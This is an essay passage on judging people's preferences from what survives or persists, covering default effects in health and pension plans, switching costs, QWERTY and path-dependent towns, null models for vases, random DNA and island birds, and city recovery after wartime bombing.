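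Samuelson and Zeckhauser's hardest example concerns a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Government planners offered the residents scores of possible layouts, and the residents chose one very like the old town, whose winding streets had developed over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser regard this as status quo bias and suspect that people would have kept any layout with such a long history. But residents who were losing their homes could reasonably have wanted the new town to feel familiar. The two explanations differ less than they seem to. If residents of a town built on a grid would have asked for another grid, then people in both towns had a real preference for the familiar rather than for a particular street plan.

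People may also come to like what they are used to, in which case the preference results from the persistence and cannot explain how the persistence began.

### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser stress that keeping the same option is not bias in itself, since people may still prefer what they chose. To look for bias in real decisions, they compared people who had made a choice years earlier with people of the same age who were making it for the first time.

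In 1986, Harvard University had 9,185 employees in eight health plans, several of them introduced since 1980. An earlier study had found that only about 3 per cent switched plans each year. At that rate, nearly three-quarters would still be in the same plan after ten years. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1 per cent of those who had first enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7 per cent of those who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The proportional gap was at least as wide in every other age group. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that switching would have had to be about ten times as common to bring the earlier enrollees' choices close to the newcomers'.

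Long-standing members may have had a better reason to stay than newcomers had to join. Blue Cross let members choose their own doctors, and someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has more to lose than a newcomer. In 1985, Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept this free choice, and 466 members moved to it, far more than moved to any of the other new plans. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention the free choice of doctor as an advantage but also think the familiar name made the cheaper plan easier to consider. Either way, staying in the original plan for years had not shown that these members preferred it to every alternative.

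The same comparison found little evidence of bias in a retirement scheme for college teachers. Members could change the split of new contributions between bonds and shares every year at no cost, but only 28 per cent had ever done so. Yet long-standing and new members of the same age chose similar splits, apart from some differences among those over 50. The stability is still weak evidence of preference, because only one member in three described the original choice as informed and one in four called it a guess. Almost half chose an even split.

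Automatic enrolment provides a cleaner test, because an employer changes what happens to people who do nothing. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) examines a large American health care and insurance firm that made this change in April 1998. Until then, new employees had to sign up for the pension plan. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and paid 3 per cent of their salary into a money market fund, a cautious investment, unless they chose something else. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) uses a sample from the firm's records in which 49.1 per cent of employees took part under the old rule and 85.9 per cent under the new one.

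Madrian and Shea found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the 3 per cent contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. The two groups were otherwise similar, and for both the firm added 50 cents for each dollar saved, up to a limit. An observer who inferred preferences from what each group kept would conclude that the earlier employees were divided about saving and the later ones strongly in favour, even though the difference came mostly from the firm's decision to change the default.

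### Learning from people who go against the default

Employees who signed up when the default was to stay out, or opted out when the default was to be in, revealed what they wanted by acting against the default. Goldin and Reck use these two groups to estimate what employees prefer, although they never observe the same person under both defaults.

1. Under the old rule, 49.1 per cent enrolled against the default.
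2. Under the new rule, 14.1 per cent opted out against the default.
3. If the two groups of employees are comparable, 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2 per cent of employees would make the same choice under either rule.
4. Of these consistent employees, 49.1 / 63.2, or 77.7 per cent, prefer to enrol.

The first of the calculation's four assumptions is that the default changes only what people do, not what they want. This would fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck think that unlikely here, partly because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. The second assumption is that the date someone joined the firm is unrelated to how they would choose under each rule.

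Third, people who would choose the same option under both rules must prefer that option. This assumption fails for an employee who would stay out under either rule because she always puts today's spending first, and who would regret it later. Comparing defaults cannot correct a mistake that people make under both. Fourth, the default must not push anyone in the opposite direction, so no employee would enrol only when the firm leaves them out by default.

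The other 36.8 per cent of employees would go along with either default, so their behaviour alone does not show what they prefer. The share of all employees who would prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 49.1 per cent, if none of this group wanted the pension, to 85.9 per cent, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions about who follows defaults and why.

| Assumption | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
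|---|---|---|
| First three only | unknown | at least 35.0% |
| All four | unknown | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and default-followers are no keener on enrolling than consistent employees | at most 77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and default-followers want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and within each such group people follow the default when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

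The data give the third row some support. In groups where more employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent ones wanted the pension, which suggests that people who follow defaults are less keen on it. The last two rows differ because they assume different reasons for following the default. People who follow it because they are more passive may want much the same things as their colleagues, whereas if people follow it because the choice hardly matters to them, more of them will be close to indifferent. In all the estimates, most employees would rather be in the plan, which could not safely be concluded from the fact that 85.9 per cent stayed in it.

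The method could be useful beyond pensions because it picks out cases where doing nothing would have led to a different result. An old tree on a family's land may have survived because felling it was too much trouble. If a road scheme would have removed the tree unless residents objected, and they did, its survival is much better evidence that they wanted it.

### When staying put is rational

People can also have good reasons to keep an arrangement they would not choose afresh, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser give several. Switching may take time or money. Comparing the alternatives may take more effort than a better one is worth, and someone who has forgotten why she made a choice may sensibly assume she had a reason. They argue that such explanations cannot account for most of their questionnaire results, because switching took no real time or money in the questions. The explanations are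 often plausible in ordinary life.

Suppose another health plan would be worth $300 a year more to Alice, but changing plans would cost her the equivalent of $500 in time and trouble. If she expects to leave her job in a year, she should stay where she is. If she expects to remain for three years, the gain is $900 and she should switch. In general, a rational person stays when

value of the alternative − value of the present arrangement < cost of switching

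where both values cover the whole period she expects to be affected. Her staying therefore puts an upper limit on how much better the alternative can be for her. It does not show that the present arrangement is better. The limit is informative if switching is cheap and nearly useless if switching is very expensive.

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, estimated the cost of switching plans for employees of a large firm that had changed its health insurance. Everyone had to choose a plan in the year of the change, but in later years anyone who did nothing kept the same plan, even though premiums had changed. Handel compared the forced choices with the later ones to separate inertia from expected medical needs and attitudes to risk. The employees behaved as if switching cost them about $2,000 on average. Some stayed in a plan after new premiums had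 made it worse than another plan in every circumstance.

This estimate also assumes that the forced choices revealed what people wanted, that their attitudes to risk stayed the same afterwards, and that the model predicts each family's medical costs about as well as the family could. If an employee's health worsened in a way the model did not capture, the estimate might count a good reason for staying as inertia.

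The $2,000 may not be a price anyone would agree to if asked, because someone who never opened the letter about new premiums did not weigh the cost of switching. What we can infer about preferences from inertia depends on its cause. Wanting to keep a trusted doctor is a preference about health care, disliking forms is a preference about paperwork, and not noticing the alternatives is not a preference. In California's insurance marketplace from 2014 to 2018, economists attributed nearly all of the inertia to inattention and hassle, and little to people's wish to keep their doctors.

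Persistence may be useful even when it doesn't reflect a preference. In Handel's simulations, policies that reduced inertia improved individuals' choices, but those choices made adverse selection much worse. Adverse selection occurs when people who expect high medical bills gather in the most generous insurance plans, which raises the price of those plans and drives healthier people out.

Staying with something can also show that it is good enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model in which a shopper picks at random between two brands that seem identical and keeps buying the one she picked if it proves reliable. After ten years, her loyalty shows that the brand met some minimum standard, because she would have dropped it if it had kept breaking. But it is not evidence that she prefers it to the other brand, which she has never tried.

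### Keyboards and the need to switch together

Sometimes nobody can make a worthwhile change alone. Suppose a keyboard is worth 10 points to each typist when everyone uses it. A better one would be worth 12 if everyone changed, but only 5 to someone who changed alone, because employers and teachers would still use the old one. Every typist would prefer a general switch but has good reason not to go first. This is one form of lock-in, where something persists because switching takes money, effort or coordination, even if people might prefer an alternative. A typist who stays with the old keyboard reveals only that she prefers 10 points to 5, because she was never offered the choice between 10 and 12.

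The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the standard English keyboard persisted through lock-in. Its layout dates from the 1870s, when the metal arms of early typewriters tended to jam. Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but it did not replace QWERTY, even though US Navy experiments cited by David found that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

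Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy experiments had compared the two groups of typists poorly, and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, had been the Navy's expert on such studies. They gave more weight to a 1956 government study in which typists needed more than 25 four-hour days of training to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. When QWERTY typists then also received extra training, they improved more than the Dvorak typists did. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had competed with several other layouts in its early years.

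QWERTY's survival is not good evidence that typists prefer it, even if it is a poor example of a market stuck with a clearly worse product. Most people learned QWERTY on whatever keyboard they were given and never compared it with another layout. Their behaviour is consistent with liking QWERTY, finding the layouts about equal, or thinking Dvorak slightly better but not worth a month's practice. Modern computers can change layouts in software, so typists no longer need a new machine to switch, but they still have to retrain.

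### Towns that outlived their reasons

Lock-in on a larger scale may explain why some towns are where they are. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that grew up beside rapids and waterfalls. Boats could not pass these points, so people had to carry goods overland (portage). Traders and suppliers settled there, and in some places the falls later powered early factories. Many of the sites, including Richmond, Virginia, are on the fall line, where rivers in the south-eastern United States cross their last rapids before the sea.

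Because the fall line crosses many rivers, researchers can compare each crossing with other places on the same river and with places on the fall line that have no large river. Bleakley and Lin found that the old portage sites still affect where people live, though their original advantages became obsolete long ago. This is path dependence, in which an early event keeps affecting the outcome after its original cause has disappeared.

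Two explanations for why people stayed have different implications for what residents want. The town may have already had houses, roads and workshops that would have been wasteful to abandon, an advantage that should fade as the old buildings wear out. Or people may stay because other people are there, with their jobs, shops and customers, in which case a town can sustain itself indefinitely. In a later paper excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Bleakley and Lin favour the second explanation because the towns have lasted so long after their old advantages disappeared. They contrast it with models in which natural features alone determine the size of every city.

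Someone who moves to Richmond today may strongly prefer to live there, but probably because of the jobs and the people. Her preference gives little reason to think that she values the rapids, or that she would choose the site if the whole population could start again. The evidence also does not show that another site would suit everyone better.

*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2018) examines a case in which one population did start again. Britain and France both had networks of Roman towns. After the western Roman Empire collapsed, town life ended for a time in Britain but continued on a smaller scale in France. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, they were on Roman sites more often in France than in Britain, and the difference remains today.

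The new British sites also had better access to naturally navigable water, at a time when water transport was important. Many French towns stayed where the Romans had put them, without such access. The British founders were roughly like new Harvard employees choosing a health plan for the first time, while the French townspeople were more like members who had joined years before. The comparison between Britain and France is less tidy than the one at Harvard, because the two countries also differed in their coastlines, politics and trade. Still, it suggests that a French town's survival for more than a thousand years is weak evidence that people would have chosen the same site if they had been starting afresh.

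## Choosing the null model

Whether an old vase or a French town is evidence of preference depends on what would have happened to it if people had not cared about it. Observers can rarely see this, so they have to assume it, and two observers with different assumptions can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Forty vases and some dust

Suppose the houses on one street held 40 vases ten years ago and 36 are still whole. If indifferent households break 10 per cent of their vases each year, a vase in their care has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of lasting ten years, and only about 14 should be left. The residents therefore very likely took care of their vases. But if the vases are on high shelves, where indifferent households break only 1 per cent a year, about 36 should be left anyway, so their survival is no evidence of care.

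Few people would confuse 1 per cent with 10, but smaller differences also matter.

| Yearly loss rate if people are indifferent | Expected survivors out of 40 | Chance of 36 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.2 | 66% |
| 2% | 32.7 | 12% |
| 3% | 29.5 | 1% |
| 10% | 13.9 | less than one in a trillion |

An observer who assumes a breakage rate of 2 per cent has only weak evidence of care, while one who assumes 3 per cent can be fairly confident of it. Hardly anyone knows the rate in an ordinary living room that precisely. The last column also assumes that vases break independently. If one clumsy lodger could break a dozen, large groups of vases survive by luck more often, and 36 survivors are weaker evidence of care than the table suggests.

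A null model can also be wrong about what happens to neglected things. Shah imagines a machine that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't model dust settling by itself. In its null model, neglected vases stay clean, so when it finds a dusty one it infers that Alice wants dust. Searching the rest of the house makes the error worse, because the machine treats every dusty vase as further evidence that she wants dust.

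Shah also considers a machine that has no model of how the world changes and preserves whatever is common. It might protect vases, because most vases are intact. It might also stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have any.

### Random DNA as a control

Geneticists have tried to measure a null model by experiment. They disagree about why cells copy so much of their DNA into RNA, a process called transcription. The ENCODE project reported that human cells transcribe at least 75 per cent of the genome, although only about 2 per cent codes for proteins. Some biologists take this as a sign of many undiscovered functional elements, while others think that cells start transcription in many places by accident. The dispute is about what DNA does rather than how long it lasts, but it also depends on what one would see without selection.

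To decide between them, one would want to know how much of a functionless genome a cell would transcribe. The biologist Sean Eddy, whose article *The ENCODE project* (2013) criticised the publicity around ENCODE's results, proposed putting millions of letters of random DNA into a cell and comparing the activity of that DNA with that of the cell's own genome.

Early tests with short sequences suggested that random DNA easily produces some signs of function. *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), a blog post by one of the researchers involved, describes an experiment that tested whether pieces of DNA could affect the activity of a nearby gene. As a control, the team used 1,300 scrambled versions of real sequences. Most of them had a reproducible effect on the gene, so if that effect defined functional DNA, most random DNA would be functional.

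Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, tried something closer to Eddy's experiment. They took a stretch of about 101,000 letters around the human gene *HPRT1* and built it with the letters in reverse order. This destroys the gene and the signals that control it, but keeps the proportions of the four letters, the runs of a single letter and the spacing of repeats. They then put the reversed DNA into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

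The yeast transcribed the reversed human sequence widely. Both it and the ordinary human sequence had around three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 letters as the yeast's own genome. At eight of these sites, the researchers inserted a gene that the yeast needed for growth, and it worked at all eight. Gvozdenov and colleagues (2023) likewise found that yeast made about as much RNA from randomly generated DNA as from its own genes.

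In the mouse cells, the reversed DNA produced almost no RNA. The researchers detected zero to four fragments from it, compared with a typical 10 to 30 from gene-free stretches of mouse DNA of about the same length. The ordinary human version worked normally in the same kind of cell, so a failure of the method doesn't explain the result. The baseline therefore depends on the host. Widespread transcription is weak evidence of function in yeast but may be much better evidence in a mouse.

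Reversing the DNA had also turned every G followed by C into C followed by G, a pair that is rare in mammals. The number of these pairs rose from 1,202 to 4,499, and the mouse cells put a repressive chemical mark on the regions richest in them. The control might therefore have been silent because of how the researchers had made it. To check, they built another version with none of these pairs. The mark disappeared, but the DNA stayed silent.

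One reversed stretch is still a small sample. Even non-conserved long RNAs start only about once every 50,000 to 100,000 letters in the human genome, so a random sequence of this length might be silent by chance. Camellato and colleagues also caution that other types of mouse cell might treat the reversed stretch differently.

### What each kind of shuffling keeps

In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (2026), Adey, Maddock and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole genome using Puffin-D, a computer model trained on human data to predict where transcription starts. It predicted 2.26 million start sites in the native genome, close to the 2.22 million in an experimental dataset, and correctly predicted none in Camellato and colleagues' reversed sequences. Adey and colleagues then ran the model on several randomized versions of the genome.

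| Version of the genome | What it keeps | Predicted start sites | Native count divided by this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | everything | 2,258,412 | 1 |
| Reversed | letter proportions, runs and repeats, in mirror order | 522,771 | 4 |
| Shuffled in 100-letter windows, keeping pairs | how often each letter follows each other letter locally | 444,570 | 5 |
| Shuffled over longer stretches, keeping pairs | how often each letter follows each other letter overall | 17,272 | 131 |
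| Shuffled in 100-letter windows, single letters | local letter proportions | 8,498 | 266 |
| Shuffled over longer stretches, single letters | overall letter proportions | 101 | about 22,000 |

All of these versions are random in some sense, yet the native genome has from four to 22,000 times as many start sites as they do. The reversed version has nearly a quarter of the native number without any evolved signals. Someone who used only the last version for comparison might conclude that almost no start sites in the human genome arise by accident. Adey and colleagues conclude that background noise cannot account for most transcription, and they cautiously base this main conclusion on the smallest excess.

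That does not mean that most transcription is functional. Shuffling letters removes the effects of selection, but also those of any other process that affects their order, such as mutation. Some mutations happen more often than others, and over time these biases could produce sequences that resemble start sites more often than shuffled DNA does, without benefiting anything. Adey and colleagues point out that this would fit their results, because the predicted number of start sites fell as the shuffling destroyed more of the local composition. But the strongest mutation bias in the human genome is against the pair CG, and removing that pair from the reversed human sequence had not made mouse cells transcribe it.

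A null model for testing selection should therefore include mutation with all its biases. Nobody yet knows enough about what makes a transcription start site to build such a model reliably. Austen Ganley, one of Adey's co-authors, says in Cai (2026), *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, that experiments might put an upper limit on the amount of transcription that mutation bias could explain, but he expects it to be very difficult to tell bias from selection for any single transcript.

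The biochemist Larry Moran rejects the study's conclusion. In *Pervasive transcription = genes + noise* (2026), he estimates that genes cover about 45 per cent of the genome, mostly introns, which cells transcribe and then cut out. Old viruses, mobile DNA and broken genes might add another 5 per cent. Known sources would then account for most of the 75 per cent. He also objects that the study counts start sites without measuring how much DNA cells transcribe from them. Because there are two million start sites and probably no more than 25,000 genes, he thinks the obvious explanation is that most of the sites have no biological role.

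Moran may well be right about that even if the native genome differs greatly from a shuffled one. Graham Jones, a reader of his blog, suggests that natural selection may have preserved a much smaller set of ancient start sites, whose copies then spread throughout the genome. The copies would not be random, but most of them would do nothing useful. Similarly, chance alone would hardly ever put 30 identical takeaway menus in one drawer, but finding them there doesn't mean anybody wanted them.

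### Plant DNA in human cells

A null model can come from measurements instead of predictions. Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026), in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, used human cells that carry about 40 per cent of the genome of thale cress, a small weed. Plant DNA has not evolved to work in a human cell, so for this purpose it is close to random. The cells transcribed it anyway, mostly at places unrelated to the plant's own genes.

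Moran's earlier post, *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), quotes a *New Scientist* report that the non-coding plant DNA in this experiment had about 80 per cent as many start sites per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA. By this measure, the human genome exceeds the baseline by only about a quarter, whereas in Adey and colleagues' predictions it exceeded even the most active randomized genome more than fourfold. If the plant DNA is a fair baseline, about four in five human non-coding start sites might be noise.

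The two figures measure different things, since one covers only non-coding DNA in one cell line and the other covers predictions for the whole genome. Plant DNA also differs in composition from neglected human DNA, which may make accidental start sites more or less common in it. Moran concludes that almost all the activity ENCODE recorded is noise. Ganley and colleagues conclude that human transcription is a mixture of noise and function, partly because the shortage in plant DNA was greater for RNAs with the chemical tail that cells add to most finished messenger RNAs. The measured result should still lower confidence in the fourfold excess, because Puffin-D was tested on only two long random DNA sequences, and those were closely related.

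A native sequence can also be *less* active than its null model. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, note that random DNA often has some activity, which implies that evolution may suppress unwanted activity as well as create useful activity. *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA* (2026), a study of bacteria, reports some evidence that could fit this. The bacterial genome contained more promoters, the switches that start transcription, than expected by chance. But when the researchers mutated non-promoter sequences, new promoters appeared more readily in random DNA than in DNA from the genome.

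If households that didn't care about their vases would still have 14 out of 40, and only two are left, somebody probably wanted to get rid of them. An observer who looks only for things that survived better than expected will miss this evidence of what people dislike.

### Birds that never share an island

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how much a null model should keep. In 1975 Jared Diamond reported that some pairs of similar bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, never lived on the same island. On a map, each pair formed a pattern like a checkerboard. Diamond thought that competition kept them apart.

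In 1979, Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked what patterns would appear without competition. They reassigned species to islands at random, but kept the number of islands each species lived on and the number of species on each island the same. Gotelli and McCabe (2002) recount in *Species co-occurrence* that many of the patterns Diamond had attributed to competition also appeared in these random communities.

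Keeping both sets of totals allows for some islands being bigger than others and some birds being more common, but competition may have helped to determine those totals. Imagine ten islands and two species of pigeon, each on five islands and never together. If the null model fixes only the number of islands for each species, there are 252 ways to place the second pigeon, and only one of them avoids the first. The observed pattern then has a probability of 1 in 252, which is good evidence that something keeps the pigeons apart.

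If the model also fixes the number of species on each island, the evidence disappears. Every island has exactly one pigeon species, so every permitted rearrangement must do the same. The species never share an island in any of the 252 arrangements, and the observed separation has a probability of 1. Real datasets have many more species, which leaves more room for rearrangement, but Diamond raised an objection of this kind. He argued that Connor and Simberloff had unknowingly built the effects of competition into their model through its constraints.

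The ecologists Robert Colwell and David Winkler called this the Narcissus effect. Gotelli, in a 2001 review, defines null models as ones that "deliberately exclude a mechanism of interest". The Narcissus effect occurs when the data used to build the model already reflect that mechanism. Suppose a researcher estimates the baseline loss rate for vases by asking vase owners how many they have broken. The owners like their vases and are careful, so they break only 1 per cent a year. The researcher mistakes this for the loss rate without care, calculates that 36 of the 40 vases on the street should have survived anyway, and concludes that nobody there cares about vases.

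Colwell and Winkler also warned against treating a null model as randomness itself. In a passage quoted by McClain (2007), they say researchers compare their data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world". Rejecting such a model doesn't show which part of it was wrong.

Gotelli and McCabe tested Diamond's idea more broadly. They collected 96 published tables that showed which species lived at which sites, and made 1,000 random versions of each. Like Connor and Simberloff, they kept both sets of totals, which if anything should have hidden some of the effect. For each pair of species they calculated a separation score,

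(*R*₁ − *S*)(*R*₂ − *S*)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the numbers of sites with each species and *S* is the number with both. The two pigeons would score 5 × 5 = 25, and if they shared all their islands they would score zero. On average, the real communities scored 2.63 standard deviations above the random ones, so species shared sites less often than the null model predicted.

Gotelli and McCabe still declined to call this a definitive test of competition. Two bird species may live on different islands because one needs forest and the other needs grassland, or because they evolved in different places and never spread. The null model included none of these explanations, so its failure supports all of them. Connor and Simberloff were still disputing the island evidence more than 30 years later, with Michael Collins, in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (2013).

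### Building a null model for a household

The null model for a vase should leave out the household's interest in the vase and change as little else as possible. It should still include the people, their children, visitors and habits, and the other things they care about, which can also protect the vase. For example, a family that puts everything breakable out of reach for a toddler's sake will have few accidents even with a vase that nobody likes. RLSP's null model is roughly of this kind, since the indifferent Alice still walks around the room and pursues her other goals.

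Adey and colleagues' results show how much the surroundings can matter. About 40 per cent of the human genome consists of repeats, most of them mobile DNA. When the researchers shuffled the letters of the repeats in an otherwise normal genome, Puffin-D predicted 255,512 start sites in them. When they also shuffled the rest of the genome, it predicted only 73 in the repeats.

Objects in the comparison should also be about as sturdy as the one under test and face about the same risks. Researchers who test gene-finding software have a similar difficulty. One database listed 46,993 predicted human genes when only 26,976 had experimental support, so researchers needed DNA without genes to measure how often the programs were wrong. According to Caballero, Smit and colleagues (2014), in *Realistic artificial DNA sequences as negative controls for computational genomics*, shuffled DNA can make the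 programs look more accurate than they are. They wanted a control that matched the genome except that it had no functional elements, so they generated artificial DNA with realistic local composition and inserted artificially aged repeats.

Even this careful control could contain some of the effect. Caballero and colleagues modelled the composition on the 17 per cent of the human genome left after they removed known genes, repeats and several other kinds of sequence. Any undiscovered functional elements would still have been in that 17 per cent. With household objects, too, we can exclude only the forms of care we know about.

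Using one average loss rate for objects that are lost at different rates is a subtler mistake. Suppose that 20 of the 40 vases are on high shelves, where indifferent households break 1 per cent of them a year, and the other 20 are in hallways, where they break 19 per cent. The average rate of 10 per cent predicts about 14 survivors after ten years, but about 20 would survive, nearly all of them on shelves. After 50 years the average rate predicts 0.2 survivors, and the correct calculation predicts 12. An observer using the average rate would find 60 times as many old vases as expected and could easily think that the street had treasured them.

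This error grows with time because vulnerable objects disappear early, so the survivors are increasingly those that were never at much risk. The oldest things in a house may therefore not be the best evidence of what its occupants value. It helps to sort the objects by risk before counting them, as far as possible, and to judge that risk by something other than how well they survived.

The count also has to include the losses. Thirty-six intact vases are strong evidence of care if there were 40 to begin with and indifferent households break 10 per cent a year. If there were 100, neglect would leave about 35 at the same breakage rate. A visitor who sees only the 36 cannot tell which case is true. Drawing conclusions from survivors without allowing for the losses is called survivorship bias. Li and colleagues describe it as a basic difficulty of their field, since biologists can study only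 the organisms and fossils that survived.

Old photographs, inventories and auction records can help recover the original number of vases. But people are more likely to photograph or insure things they value, so these records may leave out neglected vases. A list that covers everything regardless of value, such as a landlord's inventory of a furnished flat, would be a better starting point.

Observers also need to count the features they examined. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* compares every pair of species in each island group with a million random communities. The 150 species on the Bismarck islands form 11,175 pairs. If the birds were distributed at random and each test had a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, about 560 pairs would still look significant.

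A simple, strict remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, each pair would need a probability below about 1 in 220,000. A million random communities are enough for a rough estimate of a probability that small, but a thousand are far too few. The same correction applies to a robot that examines 200 objects in a house and reports the ten whose survival is most surprising. It is harder to apply to a human visitor who remarks on one old vase, because the visitor may have glanced at hundreds of other things without counting them.

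Finally, researchers can test the null model itself. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend trying such models on artificial data in which the researcher already knows whether there is a pattern. For preferences, one could simulate many households that don't care about their vases and see how often a program infers that they do. Shah and colleagues' tests of RLSP did not measure this error rate. It would also help to repeat the analysis with several plausible loss rates and report where the conclusion changes, which for the 40 vases would be somewhere between 2 and 3 per cent.

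### Abandoned houses

An abandoned house seems like a natural control, because nobody maintains it. It works best for features that mainly need protection from the weather. If the roofs of empty cottages fall in within 40 years and those of similar occupied cottages do not, the difference is probably due to upkeep.

A baseline without people is misleading for things that people themselves endanger. In an empty house, nobody knocks over the vases or wears out the carpet. If vases in empty houses break at 1 per cent a year, and those in houses full of indifferent people at 10 per cent, using the empty houses as the baseline would make the 36 surviving vases look like no evidence of care. Some things also last far longer without people than anybody would have kept them, such as the loaves of bread that the eruption at Pompeii carbonized nearly two thousand years ago, which still exist.

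Abandonment can also make losses more common than indifference would. Thieves and vandals get into an empty house, and once the roof leaks, damp ruins what is below it. People who don't care about a vase still mend the roof and heat the rooms for their own comfort, which protects the vase too. Also, if the owners had time to pack before they left, they took the things they valued most, so the objects left behind are not a fair sample of what the house once held.

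Eddy's experiment avoids most of these problems because it puts the random DNA into a living cell, where all the usual machinery is at work but the sequence has no evolved role. The nearest equivalent for a vase would be a home whose occupants have no attachment to its contents, such as a furnished flat where the landlord chose the ornaments. The tenants cook, hold parties and bump into shelves like anyone else. But they may lose their deposit if they break something, so they would break things somewhat less often than people with no reason to be careful.

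## Evidence stronger than survival: repair, cost and independent cases

A repaired vase is better evidence of care than one that never broke. An observer has to know the baseline loss rate to learn anything from survival, but broken vases never mend themselves. Suppose a household that cares about its vase would repair it 30 per cent of the time if it broke, and an indifferent household 1 per cent of the time. A repair then multiplies by 30 the odds that the household cares. Five years of survival at a monthly risk of 2 per cent multiplied those odds by only a little over three.

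We learn much less from an unrepaired vase. With the same figures, the odds shift towards indifference by a factor of only 1.4 (99 to 70), because many loved vases are beyond repair.

Recovery needs a null model too. A burnt wood may grow back without anyone's help, so its return is no evidence that people wanted it.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

Cities are a harder case because people may rebuild them for several reasons. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein examined Japanese cities after the Allied bombing of the Second World War. The raids hit 66 cities, destroyed almost half their buildings and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population to death or flight. Davis and Weinstein could compare the bombed cities with the roughly 80 per cent of cities in their study that the raids left virtually untouched.

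Davis and Weinstein tested whether, among 303 cities, those that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterwards. A city's growth in the war years also reflected earlier trends, so they used only the part they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. They then estimated how much of the loss cities made up, with a coefficient of 0 meaning that the loss was permanent and −1 that a city had fully regained its relative size.

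For growth up to 1960 the coefficient was −1.048, which means that a city cut by the bombing from 100,000 people to 60,000, relative to other cities, would have recovered to about 102,000 by then. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for prewar growth, the coefficient was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so full recovery may have taken nearly 20 years.

The durability of the buildings can't explain this recovery, since so many had been destroyed. Random growth, the equivalent of drift for cities, can't explain it either, because a city that had shrunk by chance would have no tendency to regain its old size. Government money also made little difference. In the four most heavily damaged cities, populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and government money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

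Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered mainly because of geography. Bombs don't remove a river, a coast or a plain, and the regions of Japan that were most densely settled in 1600 were mostly still the most densely settled in 1998. If they are right, the recovery is evidence that people valued what the sites offered, but not necessarily that they valued the cities that had stood there.

Many people may have gone home. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1 per cent of the population, and most of the missing residents were alive elsewhere. Their return would also reveal a preference, but one for familiar places and people. It can't fully explain the recovery of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population. The city still returned to its pre-war trend, a little more slowly than other cities.

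*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) studies Hiroshima block by block. The bomb destroyed nearly everything within two kilometres of the centre and killed almost everyone within one, yet the centre was the city's main hub again within five years. The blocks that had lost the most people grew fastest, with a coefficient of −0.71 by 1950. Most of the rebuilding was private, since the bomb had destroyed or damaged some 70,000 buildings and the city could provide only 3,000 homes in those years.

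Geography explains much less at this scale. Most of Hiroshima is on a flat river delta, and the centre's recovery did not depend on altitude, access to water or the other features that Takeda and Yamagishi measured. They suggest that people moved back because they expected others to do the same, and a crowded centre has more jobs, customers and amenities. Their model of the city, which is based on this idea, has a second possible outcome in which the centre stays empty because everyone expects it to.

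The residents have the same preferences in both outcomes. The rebuilding is therefore good evidence that people wanted a busy centre, but weak evidence that they wanted it on that site, as with the portage towns that outlasted their rapids. However, Takeda and Yamagishi had to estimate the model from data for 1955 to 1975, after the recovery was over, and they can't completely rule out an unmeasured advantage of the centre.

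### A cathedral and a shrine

The people who paid to rebuild Notre-Dame in Paris were giving money for a particular building. After the fire of 15 April 2019, 340,000 donors in more than 150 countries gave €845 million, according to *How can you support us?*, a page from Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris, the public body in charge of the work. The body spent €150 million on making the cathedral safe and €552 million on restoring it, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024. Adamson (2024), in *Notre Dame's restoration surplus of nearly $150M will be used for future preservation*, reported that about €140 million was left over.

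A few very large gifts can make a building look widely loved. Al Arabiya's *Notre Dame rebuild donations reach 985 million* (2021) records that the oil company Total gave €100 million, almost an eighth of the whole sum. The 340,000 donors are better evidence of how many people cared, though not of how much each of them cared.

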